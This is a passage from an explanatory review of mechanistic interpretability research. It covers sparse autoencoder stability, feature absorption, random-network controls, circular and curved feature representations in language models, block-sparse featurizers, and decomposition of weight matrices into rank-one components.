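Although the unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, as a group they occupied much the same subspace in every run, so they weren't just noise. The researchers showed how this can happen using artificial activations built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Because those 20 directions are crowded into a plane, different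 selections of them describe the activations about equally well.

All 20 features were real by construction, so failing the seed test may only show that the method can't identify the true units. But a plane with no separate units, such as the colour wheel, could produce the same instability, and the seed test can't distinguish the two cases.

Passing the test is not conclusive either, because a method can give the same wrong answer every time. Older SAEs with an L1 penalty were much more stable, with 81 percent of their latents stable and only 0.3 percent unstable, but they explained less of the variance, 83 percent against 89 percent for TopK at a similar number of active latents. Principal components also come out the same every time on the same data, and few people would take them for a network's concepts.

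### One dictionary, two readings

Two runs could learn identical directions and still activate different latents on the same input. Suppose a dictionary contains a direction for each of the four combinations of colour and shape. The ambiguous activation (1, 1, 1, 1) from the two-object example is then either red circle plus blue square or red square plus blue circle. Both sums are exact and use two latents, so two encoders with this dictionary could activate different pairs.

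*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that this problem can arise in general and gives conditions that rule it out. Roughly, the SAE must reconstruct activations accurately, the latents must occur in varied enough combinations, and the latents that any two inputs use must have directions nearly at right angles to one another. Two SAEs that meet these conditions have nearly the same directions and strengths, apart from order and sign. Researchers can estimate the angle condition from data because it concerns only combinations that occur.

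Nelson and colleagues then changed the TopK design to fit the theory. They allowed negative strengths, added a penalty on overlap between latents that are likely to interact, and replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its output over five steps. To compare runs, they divided the number of latents active in both by the number active in either. The third column of the table converts this ratio into a rough count of shared latents out of the 40 active on each token of Pythia 160M.

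| Design | Active in both ÷ active in either | Roughly how many of 40 agree | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.40 | 23 | 0.166 |
| With negative strengths | 0.63 | 31 | 0.177 |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.53 | 28 | 0.179 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.38 | 22 | 0.148 |

Allowing negative strengths clearly helped. The full design rebuilt activations best but was slightly less consistent than plain TopK. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle is optimisation, so poor training is still a possible explanation for the inconsistency. None of these designs comes close to finding the same directions twice on a real language model.

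### Why a latent for "starts with S" misses "short"

Changing the size of a dictionary often changes its latents, and some of these changes are harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE in which one latent was active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". This is ordinary splitting, and a reader could easily merge the two latents back into one.

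Absorption is harder to notice. Let f₁ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and f₂ its direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Ignoring other features, the activation is f₁ for "sun" and f₁ + f₂ for "short". An SAE can reconstruct both activations perfectly in two ways.

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "S" latent | f₁ | f₁ |
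| Direction of the "short" latent | f₂ | f₁ + f₂ |
| Strengths on "sun" ("S", "short") | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Strengths on "short" ("S", "short") | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Active latents on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty on "short", with λ = 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

The "S" latent stays silent on "short" if its encoder takes the dot product of the activation with f₁ − f₂, which gives 1 for "sun" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". Absorption makes the description sparser without reducing accuracy, so training favours it. This works because "short" never occurs without "starts with S". When Chanin and colleagues made all the features in a toy model independent, the SAE recovered each of them.

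They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, using an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. One latent was active on most tokens that start with "S" but not on "short", while a second was active on variants of the word "short". The second latent's direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly the same amount.

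Ablation confirmed that the model relied on this contribution. When the model had to name the first letter of "short", removing the "short" latent had a far larger effect than removing any other latent. The effect disappeared when the researchers took the "starts with S" component out of the latent's direction and repeated the ablation.

Chanin and colleagues detected absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found it more often in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main latent does not activate at all and a single other latent clearly takes its place.

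This is strong evidence that latents need not match the network's units, but it isn't evidence against the units themselves. A linear probe found one direction for "starts with S" that covers "short", and the ablation showed that the model uses that direction for this word, so the exception comes from the dictionary.

### Stitching dictionaries and taking latents apart

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests the more demanding idea that sparse autoencoders find a canonical set of units, which the paper defines as one that is unique, complete and atomic. A set is atomic if its units don't break down further.

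To test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had learned a complete dictionary, researchers inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the new latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the new latent duplicated information already in the smaller dictionary, and the researchers could replace the corresponding older latents with it. They compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and found both kinds of latent.

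Larger dictionaries do more than divide the latents of smaller ones into finer ones. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the closest latent in the dictionary with 768 had a similarity of only about 0.3. When the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose twice as much as the larger one's. This finding alone is compatible with a true list of units that is too long for small dictionaries to hold.

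The evidence against atomic latents came from a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE instead of on activations. Leask and colleagues took a dictionary of 49,152 latents and rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To check such results, they gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent out of five. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

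The parts are clearly related to the whole, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem that the whole is built from them. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may also have a component of its own. A meta-SAE will also divide any set of vectors into parts, just as an ordinary SAE will. In the toy models of correlated features, related concepts had overlapping directions because the overlap made decoding easier. If language models do the same, the direction for Einstein could overlap with the one for science without being built from it. Leask and colleagues did establish that a latent can't be assumed to be atomic just because its dictionary is large.

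### The case for atomic features

The most direct reply is Peng and colleagues' theory of atomic features, which assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a dictionary of M. If the directions are sufficiently independent and every combination of K directions occurs with enough variety in their strengths, the dictionary is unique in a strong sense. No other exact dictionary can represent every input with fewer than K directions, and an exact dictionary with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K of them on some inputs.

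This is consistent with the earlier example, where the directions could be either red, blue, circle and square or four memorised combinations. The theorem doesn't apply there because red and blue never occur together and all strengths are 0 or 1. If the inputs also include a pale red circle, with strengths (0.3, 0, 1, 0), the memorised combinations can no longer rebuild each input with a single direction.

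A second theorem covers dictionaries too small to hold all the features. With suitable sparsity, they should still recover the most common ones, whose frequency is large compared with the combined frequency of the features left out. This predicts that common latents will be stable and rare ones unstable. In GPT-2, stable latents were active more than twice as often as unstable ones, which fits the prediction.

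Peng and colleagues report three main results from their two text-to-vector models.

- About 70 percent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries.
- Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions. Principal components shared at most 15 percent, and usually almost none.
- In some cases a general latent faded as the dictionary grew and later returned. A latent for words beginning with "a" first lost words to more specific latents and then recovered them in the largest dictionaries.

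The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents per text as the largest ones, which bears directly on absorption. At least in this case, the general latent had faded because the dictionary was too sparse, not because the feature had no fixed identity.

The comparison across texts is probably the best evidence here for a shared inventory, because principal components fail the same test, but it still leaves a lot unmatched. Models that summarise a text in one vector may also differ from the inner layers of a model that predicts the next token, where Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider dictionaries. When one feature always implies another, the theory guarantees that latents will be active on the right inputs but doesn't determine their exact directions, which researchers need for steering and ablation.

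### Random networks and random dictionaries

A latent can have a clear description because the text has a clear pattern, even if the network has learned nothing. To test this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). A language model described the latents, then used the descriptions to judge where each latent was active.

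For the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to about chance only in a control where each occurrence of a token got a fresh random vector, which destroyed the patterns in the text. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may simply pass on the sparse structure of language. A random network has many latents that are active on one particular word, and these are easy to describe.

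The range of tokens that latents respond to did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while latents in the random models stayed tied to one or a few. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a random GPT-2, most of the stability across seeds disappeared, although descriptions of the latents could still score well. A high description score is therefore poor evidence of learned units, but agreement across seeds does reflect something that training put into the network.

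Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the control by keeping the network trained and making part of the dictionary random. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned. In a less strict version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

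The softer version came close to fully trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. In one comparison, it explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for the trained SAEs, and its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. It did as well or better on a test of causal editing, in which researchers try to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

But "close to random" is misleading, because a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value and still reach 0.6 with a target at right angles to that starting value. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the softer version could still learn directions much closer to a target than chance would produce.

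The fully frozen decoder is a fairer control. It explained only 58 percent of the variance, and its editing scores were about 0.6, compared with 0.73 for a trained SAE. But it matched the trained SAE, at 0.70, on a test that uses a single latent to classify texts by properties such as sentiment or language. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, one will often track a given property by chance. A high score on that test therefore doesn't validate a dictionary, and the other scores mean little unless researchers report a random baseline next to them.

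### What the dictionary fails to rebuild

The part of an activation that an SAE misses is also informative. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) treats this error as the sum of features the dictionary hasn't learned, a dense part that isn't a sparse sum, and mistakes the SAE introduces. If the dictionary were complete and left behind only noise, the error would be unrelated to the input.

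To separate them, the researchers fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the original activation. In the coloured shapes example, a dictionary with no latent for circles has an error of (0, 0, 1, 0) on any circle, which a linear map can predict by copying the third number of the activation. If the error comes from a latent that switches on at the wrong moment, it depends on a threshold, so no linear map can reproduce it exactly. Under the study's assumptions, the share of the error that the map cannot predict is an upper limit on what the SAE introduced.

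The researchers checked this on artificial activations with known parts, and the results suggested that the predictable error consists mostly of missing features and the dense part. A larger dictionary could capture the missing features, as it did with "make sure", but it would do little for a dense part, which would be an exception to the idea that activations are sums of a few units. The linear map doesn't separate the two, so a large predictable error shows that a dictionary is incomplete but not whether a complete one is possible.

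### Data with a known answer

Researchers can use artificial data to check an SAE's latents against the directions that generated the data. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four kinds of SAE, setting the number of latents and the average sparsity to match the data exactly.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a nested design called Matryoshka recovered almost none, though they explained about two thirds of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other three recovered between 7 and 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were common, which is roughly what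 the theory of atomic features predicts.

This test was hard because typical interference, √(k/d), is about 0.45, compared with 0.26 for 160 active latents in Gemma 2 2B. But TopK succeeded on the first task, so that task was solvable. The result is a clear reason not to treat good reconstruction as evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

On the artificial data that Nelson and colleagues used, TopK's directions had an average similarity of only 0.61 from one run to the next, while their full design reached 0.999. TopK probably did badly because the features in that data could have negative strengths, which it doesn't allow. Korznikov and colleagues used only positive strengths. Which method does best on artificial data therefore depends on how well its assumptions match the way the data was generated, and nobody knows which assumptions hold in a language model. On Pythia, Nelson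 and colleagues' full design was the least consistent of the four designs.

Models trained on board games are a compromise, because the network is real but researchers know the state of the board. Heap and colleagues mention work by Karvonen and others in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Useful chess concepts don't have to be rare patterns in the input, so a random network has less structure to pass on from its input than it does with language.

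### Latents as cases

Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat an SAE's latents as a useful way of dividing up activations, not as a universal list of features. Leask and colleagues likewise advise choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task. Software testing offers some support for this position. Testers often sort inputs into classes on which a program should behave alike, then test a few examples from each class, and these classes can be useful even if they don't correspond to variables in the program.

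Latents can serve as cases in the same way. A network might store colour and shape separately, while an SAE has latents for their combinations. If the network behaves the same way for all red circles, a researcher can use the red circle latent to predict that behaviour, even though the network never computes with that unit. On this view, several dictionaries can be valid at once, because one may sort the same inputs more finely than another. For facts a network has simply memorised, such as celebrities' birthdays, the individual case may even be the right unit.

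Agreement across seeds matters less for this purpose than whether the network behaves consistently within each case and whether the latent is active on every input in the case. Absorption therefore remains a problem. A latent for "starts with S" that is inactive on "short" describes a class that nobody would have chosen. The cases also provide little information about inputs outside them, such as the circle of no particular colour.

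## Representations that vary continuously along curves and surfaces

The colour wheel was an invented example of content that doesn't fit on a single line, but trained networks contain similar shapes. Researchers call these curves or surfaces in activation space manifolds, and some quantity varies along each one, such as the position in a line of text. A dictionary of straight directions can describe such a shape only by dividing it into pieces.

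### Circles for days and months

Any two numbers can be written as a pair, so *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a feature needs more than one dimension. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. If the latitude and longitude of places are independent, the pair reduces to two one-dimensional features. Dog breeds with one axis each also reduce, because only one breed is active at a time. A colour wheel doesn't reduce, because however the axes are rotated, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, and both coordinates are usually non-zero.

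They looked for such features by grouping the latents of sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their directions, rebuilding activations from one group at a time, and examining the shape the points formed. In GPT-2, three groups produced circles, one with the days of the week in order, one with the months, and one with the years of the twentieth century. All three ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 groups on a score for irreducibility. Most of the other high-scoring groups had no clear interpretation.

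They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. GPT-2 got 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions right, which is about what guessing would give, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

For the models that could do the task, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to map the activation at the day's token to a point on a circle. With the days numbered from 0 to 6, day α sits at

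(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

Monday is then at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). The researchers replaced the point for the day in the prompt with the point for another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day's answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. These two coordinates therefore carried nearly all the information about the day that later layers used in this task.

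This is good evidence that the models read the day from that plane, but it doesn't show that they add days by rotating the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a finding by Feucht and others that Llama handles cyclic quantities with ordinary base-10 addition.

### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

Even if a model represents the days of the week as seven points on a circle, the positions between those points may not mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that the activation for "very early on Monday" was slightly closer to Sunday, and the activation for "very late on Monday" was slightly closer to Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

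Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was small. Stating a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. An equally large move in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but off the ring.

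They next moved an early layer's activation around the ring at constant speed. The output changed in steps, staying nearly constant near each day and changing quickly between days. For sentences that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved from one of the two days towards the centre of the ring, not along the arc between them.

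These results favour seven separate states that lie on a circle. The staircase is the weaker part of the evidence, because researchers don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity identifies a real state. Earlier experiments had found smooth changes, but Gupta and colleagues found them only when they steered close to the output, where few layers remain to sharpen them. They also point out that weekdays are an unfavourable case for continuity, because there are only seven. A better test would use a quantity with many values that the network has to compare.

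### A curve for counting characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied such a quantity in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Predicting where a line will end in text with a fixed line width requires the number of characters so far in the line, the width of earlier lines and the length of the next word. The input consists only of tokens and doesn't include any of these numbers.

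The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation among these 150 averages. Within those dimensions, the averages formed a twisting curve that looked like a helix from some angles. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a researcher who saw only this result might have concluded that the model stores the count along a single direction.

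Removing the six-dimensional subspace hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing only that part of the activation with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line, so the curve is part of the computation. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that in a much smaller transformer trained on the same kind of task, removing the counting subspace had no effect early in training and did increasing damage as the curve formed.

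Gurnee and colleagues also explain how attention compares the count with the line width. An attention head multiplies the current token's activation by one set of weights to get a query, and an earlier token's activation by another set to get a key. The larger the dot product of the two, the more the head attends to the earlier token. Here the query contains the current count i, and the key at an earlier line break contains the line width k.

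Suppose both numbers lie on the same circle, at 2i and 2k degrees, and the head's weights rotate the count forward by 10 degrees. The dot product is then

cos(2(k − i) − 10)

with the angle in degrees. It is largest when k − i is 5, so the head attends most strongly to the line break when five characters remain, whatever the width of the line. If the model stored each number as a multiple of a single direction, the dot product would be proportional to i × k. That product keeps growing with both numbers and has no peak at any particular gap.

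The peak on a plain circle is very broad, and the dot product is still 0.98 with no characters left. Extra dimensions let the curve bend more sharply, so nearby counts differ more. The model also uses several heads with different rotations. One head gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the sum of the heads' outputs distinguished them. At the end of the process, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, where a single flat boundary separates the words that fit from most of those that don't.

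It isn't clear how general this is. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in three open models, using bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers. They found one-dimensional curves where the model could compute the quantity from the token itself. When the task required combining information across positions or extracting meaning, the representations were higher-dimensional or had no coherent shape.

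### How straight directions cover a curve

Gurnee and colleagues found the counting curve through ten latents in a learned dictionary. Each latent was active over a range of character counts, one from about 35 to 55 and another from about 45 to 65, with wider ranges at higher counts. The colour wheel shows why a dictionary would divide a curve this way.

Four latents with directions at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees can exactly reconstruct every hue on a color wheel of radius 1. The hue at 30 degrees, for example, is about 0.87 times the first direction plus 0.5 times the second. Each latent is active on half the wheel, and two are active at almost every hue. Dictionaries with more latents can also reconstruct every hue exactly, using only the two directions nearest to it.

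| Latents on the wheel | Arc on which each is active | Active at once | Total strength midway between two latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180 degrees | 2 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 90 degrees | 2 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 45 degrees | 2 | 1.02 |

All three dictionaries have zero error, but total strength falls as latents are added. A penalty on total strength therefore favours finer and finer divisions as long as the dictionary has latents available.

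Eight latents spaced around a circle of hues look like a list of separate concepts. The one at 45 degrees is active only on orange and nearby hues, so the label "orange" would pass tests of both prediction and steering. But as the hue changes, one latent fades while its neighbour grows, which suggests that each represents only a piece of a curve. Rotating all eight directions by 10 degrees would also produce a different list that works equally well.

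Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for this pattern in five kinds of sparse autoencoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B. In the best case, which they call capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole shape, and all of them are active at every point on it. In shattering, each latent covers its own region and rarely overlaps with the others. Dilution falls in between, with many partly redundant latents active at each point.

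The real dictionaries were mostly in the diluted state, and reconstructing a shape took many more latents than the shape had dimensions. Among the latents for calendar years, some were active for years with a particular last digit, while others covered particular decades. Individually, these latents look like odd, narrow concepts, but together they give a year's position on one curve.

Bhalla and colleagues then tried to group the latents that represent the same curve or surface without using labels. Grouping latents by similar direction worked poorly, although Engels and colleagues had found their circles that way, because latents that cover distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions. They got better results by modelling which latents tend to be active together or separately, after accounting for how often each one is active. This recovered known shapes for temperature,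 colour and political bias, and suggested a new one for measurement error in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues regard such grouping as a workaround, because latents that take part in several shapes make these statistical patterns less clear.

They also suggest that tiling explains why repeated training often produces different latents. It may explain part of this, but tiling can also be stable. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the counting curve in similar places, perhaps because the start of a line fixes where the first piece begins. A colour wheel has no such starting point. A latent that reappears in every dictionary could therefore still be a piece of a continuous variable.

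### Small subspaces as units

If dictionaries break up shapes because each entry is a single direction, one remedy is to give each entry several directions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) do this in *Structuring Sparsity* with block-sparse featurizers, whose dictionaries consist of blocks of, say, three directions each. For each activation, one version of the method keeps the few blocks with the greatest overall strength and sets the others to zero. The strengths within a block can take any values, including negative ones.

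A block of two directions is enough to represent the colour wheel. A hue at 30 degrees has strengths (0.87, 0.5) along them, and a pale version of the same hue might have (0.26, 0.15). The length of this pair measures how strongly the colour is present, and its angle gives the hue. Rotating the directions and strengths together doesn't change the reconstruction, so the unit is the plane, and its individual axes have no meaning.

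On artificial activations built from known shapes, the blocks recovered 93 to 97 percent of the variance in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53 percent for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This mainly shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, so the results on real networks are more informative. Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that blocks in the vision model DINOv3 rarely made effective use of more than four of their 16 available directions, so the block size did not force this result.

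The method also changes how to interpret some neurons in InceptionV1, the image network with the cat-and-car neuron. These neurons detect curved lines at particular orientations. According to Fel and colleagues, they sample one continuous space of orientations. That space also contains components that repeat every 180 degrees, which explains why some of the neurons respond both to a curve and to the same curve turned around. So a neuron can have a clear description and still be part of a larger unit.

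In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) independently tested the method on 128 artificial features, half of them straight lines and half curved. The table gives the average share of variance (R²) that each method recovered.

| Method | Features occur independently | Features occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Sparse autoencoder, with its latents grouped afterwards | 0.65 | 0.59 |
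| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The blocks did best, but some features split across two blocks, even when the dictionary had exactly one block per feature. A new rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77 to 90 percent. Other blocks combined up to three unrelated straight features. Giving the dictionary blocks of different sizes didn't fix this, because training didn't assign features to blocks of the right size. In real vision models, most features were spread over several blocks.

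A block, like a latent, is a hypothesis about the network's units. Other researchers are trying different versions of the idea. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides a language model's activation space into regions, each with its own local subspace, and reports stronger steering than with sparse autoencoders. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies blocks to models that control robots, and finds some that track the robot's progress through a task.

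### Probing for a curve

A researcher who already knows which quantity to look for can fit its curve directly. An ordinary linear probe tries to predict the quantity itself. This fails for hue, whose angle jumps from 360 degrees back to 0. The Manifold Probe, which Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduced, also learns what to predict. It searches for the smooth function of the quantity that a linear probe can predict best, then for the next best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. For a colour wheel it would find the cosine and sine of the angle. It then estimates the direction uⱼ that goes with each function fⱼ, which gives the curve

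φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

where z is the value of the quantity. Other content can share the same dimensions, as long as it is added to the curve and varies independently of z.

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, using the release dates of about 29,500 songs, films and books. The best-predicted function was almost exactly the year itself, so a single direction captures a good deal about the date. But the probe could read out further functions, which together roughly separated the decades. Adding the curve's vector for a chosen year to the activation made the model more likely to complete a prompt with a date near that year. The effect was strongest in the first half of the network and varied a lot with the target year.

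This is causal evidence for a quantity that is naturally continuous, which the weekday experiments couldn't provide. However, the method requires labels, and for large models it requires tens of thousands of examples. It can show that a curve for time exists, but it can't list all the curves in a model.

### Time, context and magnitude

Describing activations with blocks or curves still assumes that each activation is a sum of a few parts drawn from the same set at every token. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) question whether this assumption suits text, where information accumulates. In two language models, the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations at each position grew steadily through the text. The activations of at most 100 preceding tokens spanned directions that accounted for up to about 80 percent of the variance in a token's activation.

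The training objective of a sparse autoencoder treats each token separately and assumes about the same sparsity for every token. If the activations vary in more dimensions than the number of latents allowed to be active at once, even a small change in the activations has to switch some latents off and others on. Lubana and colleagues instead predict part of each activation from the preceding text and use a sparse dictionary only for the part that the text doesn't predict. This is a good argument against fixing the number of active units, but a weaker one against a fixed set of units, since later tokens may have more of them active at once.

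Non-linear interactions between features are a more direct problem. If the activation for a weekday depends on its context in a way that isn't a sum, moving the weekday part won't have the same effect in every text. Data from Gupta and colleagues give a rough measure of this. The researchers took excerpts that ended in a weekday, swapped in each of the seven days, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. If the effects of day and context were additive, every Monday would then land on the same point. The scatter within a day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the ring's radius, which leaves about an eighth of the variance. Addition is therefore a good approximation here but not exact, at least in the plane of the ring.

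The clearest counterexample comes from recurrent networks, which update a single vector as they read a sequence one item at a time. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat a list of tokens. The smallest networks stored each token at an order of magnitude that marked its place in the list, rather than using a separate direction for each place.

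Suppose the first item has strength 1 and the second 0.1, with one axis for red and one for blue. "Red, blue" is (1, 0.1) and "blue, red" is (0.1, 1). Reading the second item requires identifying the first, subtracting it and magnifying what is left. No direction or subspace belongs to the second item alone, because both items use the same axes. Larger networks trained on the same task did have linear representations, so the smaller networks may encode order by magnitude because they lack space. Still, training can produce a state that no list of subspaces describes, even when the content is a short sequence of discrete tokens.

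### An inventory of variables

Counting every hue as a unit would make the number of units endless, but hue itself can be a single unit with its own plane and a continuous value. The character count can be another, with six dimensions. A list of such units is still discrete, and most of the evidence from curves and circles is compatible with it. A list of on-off concepts doesn't account for the same evidence. For example, "between 35 and 55 characters" correctly labels one latent, but no set of such labels describes the rotation an attention head uses to compare any count with any width.

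Allowing larger units could make the claim empty, since someone could call the whole activation a single 4,096-dimensional variable. So the subspaces have to stay small, in addition to the earlier conditions that few units are active at once and that each can vary without the others. Blocks that kept filling whatever space researchers gave them would count against the inventory, but the opposite happened in DINOv3. Strong interactions would count against it just as much. For example, if the curve for character count changed its shape or orientation with the topic of the text, an experiment in one context wouldn't predict the result in another.

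Widespread magnitude codes in large transformers would be worse, because there would be no separate subspaces to list. The incoherent shapes that Bassi and Tomar found may be an early sign of one of these problems, or the models may simply never have computed those quantities cleanly. Editing the suspected variable in many contexts would help distinguish these explanations.

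## Splitting the weights instead of the activations

An activation depends on the text as well as on the network, so a method that splits activations can pick up structure that belongs only to the text. This is probably why descriptions of latents from random networks could score about as well as descriptions of latents from trained ones. The weights are the same for every input and, together with the fixed non-linear functions, determine everything the network computes. If a network consists of separate mechanisms, they must be somewhere in its weights.

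Transcoders also describe computation, but they replace an MLP layer with a wider layer of a different design, which can compute functions the original can't. Splitting the weights keeps the original architecture, because any selection of the pieces is itself a set of weights the network could have. The split still depends on the data, because researchers group weights that the network needs on the same inputs.

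### Writing a matrix as a sum

Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices that multiply an activation. The simplest kind, a rank-one matrix, consists of two vectors, v and u. Given an activation x, it produces

(v·x) u

so it reads x along one direction and writes a multiple of another. Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix W as a sum of such pieces, called components here:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

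Weights, like activations, can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so the method needs further conditions. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) looked for components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with most of them unnecessary on any one input.

In a toy model of superposition with five features in two dimensions, these conditions favour one component per feature when features rarely occur together. The model's matrix W has two rows and five columns, and each column is the direction of one feature. Splitting W into its two rows gives only two components, but almost every feature needs both. Splitting it into its five columns gives more components, but if only one feature is present, the other four columns multiply zeros and removing them changes nothing. A typical input therefore needs fewer components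 under the column split.

### Removing components at random

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, turned this idea into a training procedure. For each input, a small network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every component. The method then multiplies the component by a random mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with importance 1 stays intact, one with importance 0.4 keeps between 40 and 100 percent of its strength, and one with importance 0 can keep any amount or disappear. Training adjusts the components and the predicted importances to minimise a weighted sum of these losses:

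- The faithfulness loss is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.
- The reconstruction loss measures how far the output with masked components is from the original output. A second version masks one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy signal.
- The importance loss is the sum of gᵖ over all components, for some positive power p.

The importance loss pushes importances down, so a component's importance stays high only if reducing that component would damage the output. Without this loss, the small network could give every component an importance of 1, and nothing would be removed.

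The masks are random because removing all the unimportant components at once is too weak a test. Suppose one component adds 3u to an activation and another subtracts 3u. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, although removing either one alone would change it. A method that only removed them together could label both unimportant. It could also create a separate component for every training text and mark only that one as important, producing a lookup table with no connection to how the network works. Random masks prevent this because they partly switch on the components created for other texts, which disrupts the output.

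In the toy model, the researchers gave the method 20 components. Five matched the columns of W almost perfectly in direction and to within 1 percent in length, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

The attribution-based method of Braun and colleagues had found the same directions, but its components were about 10 percent too short. It was also hard to scale, because each component was as large as the whole network. Researchers had to choose in advance how many components an input could use. The method also estimated importance from gradients, which often poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

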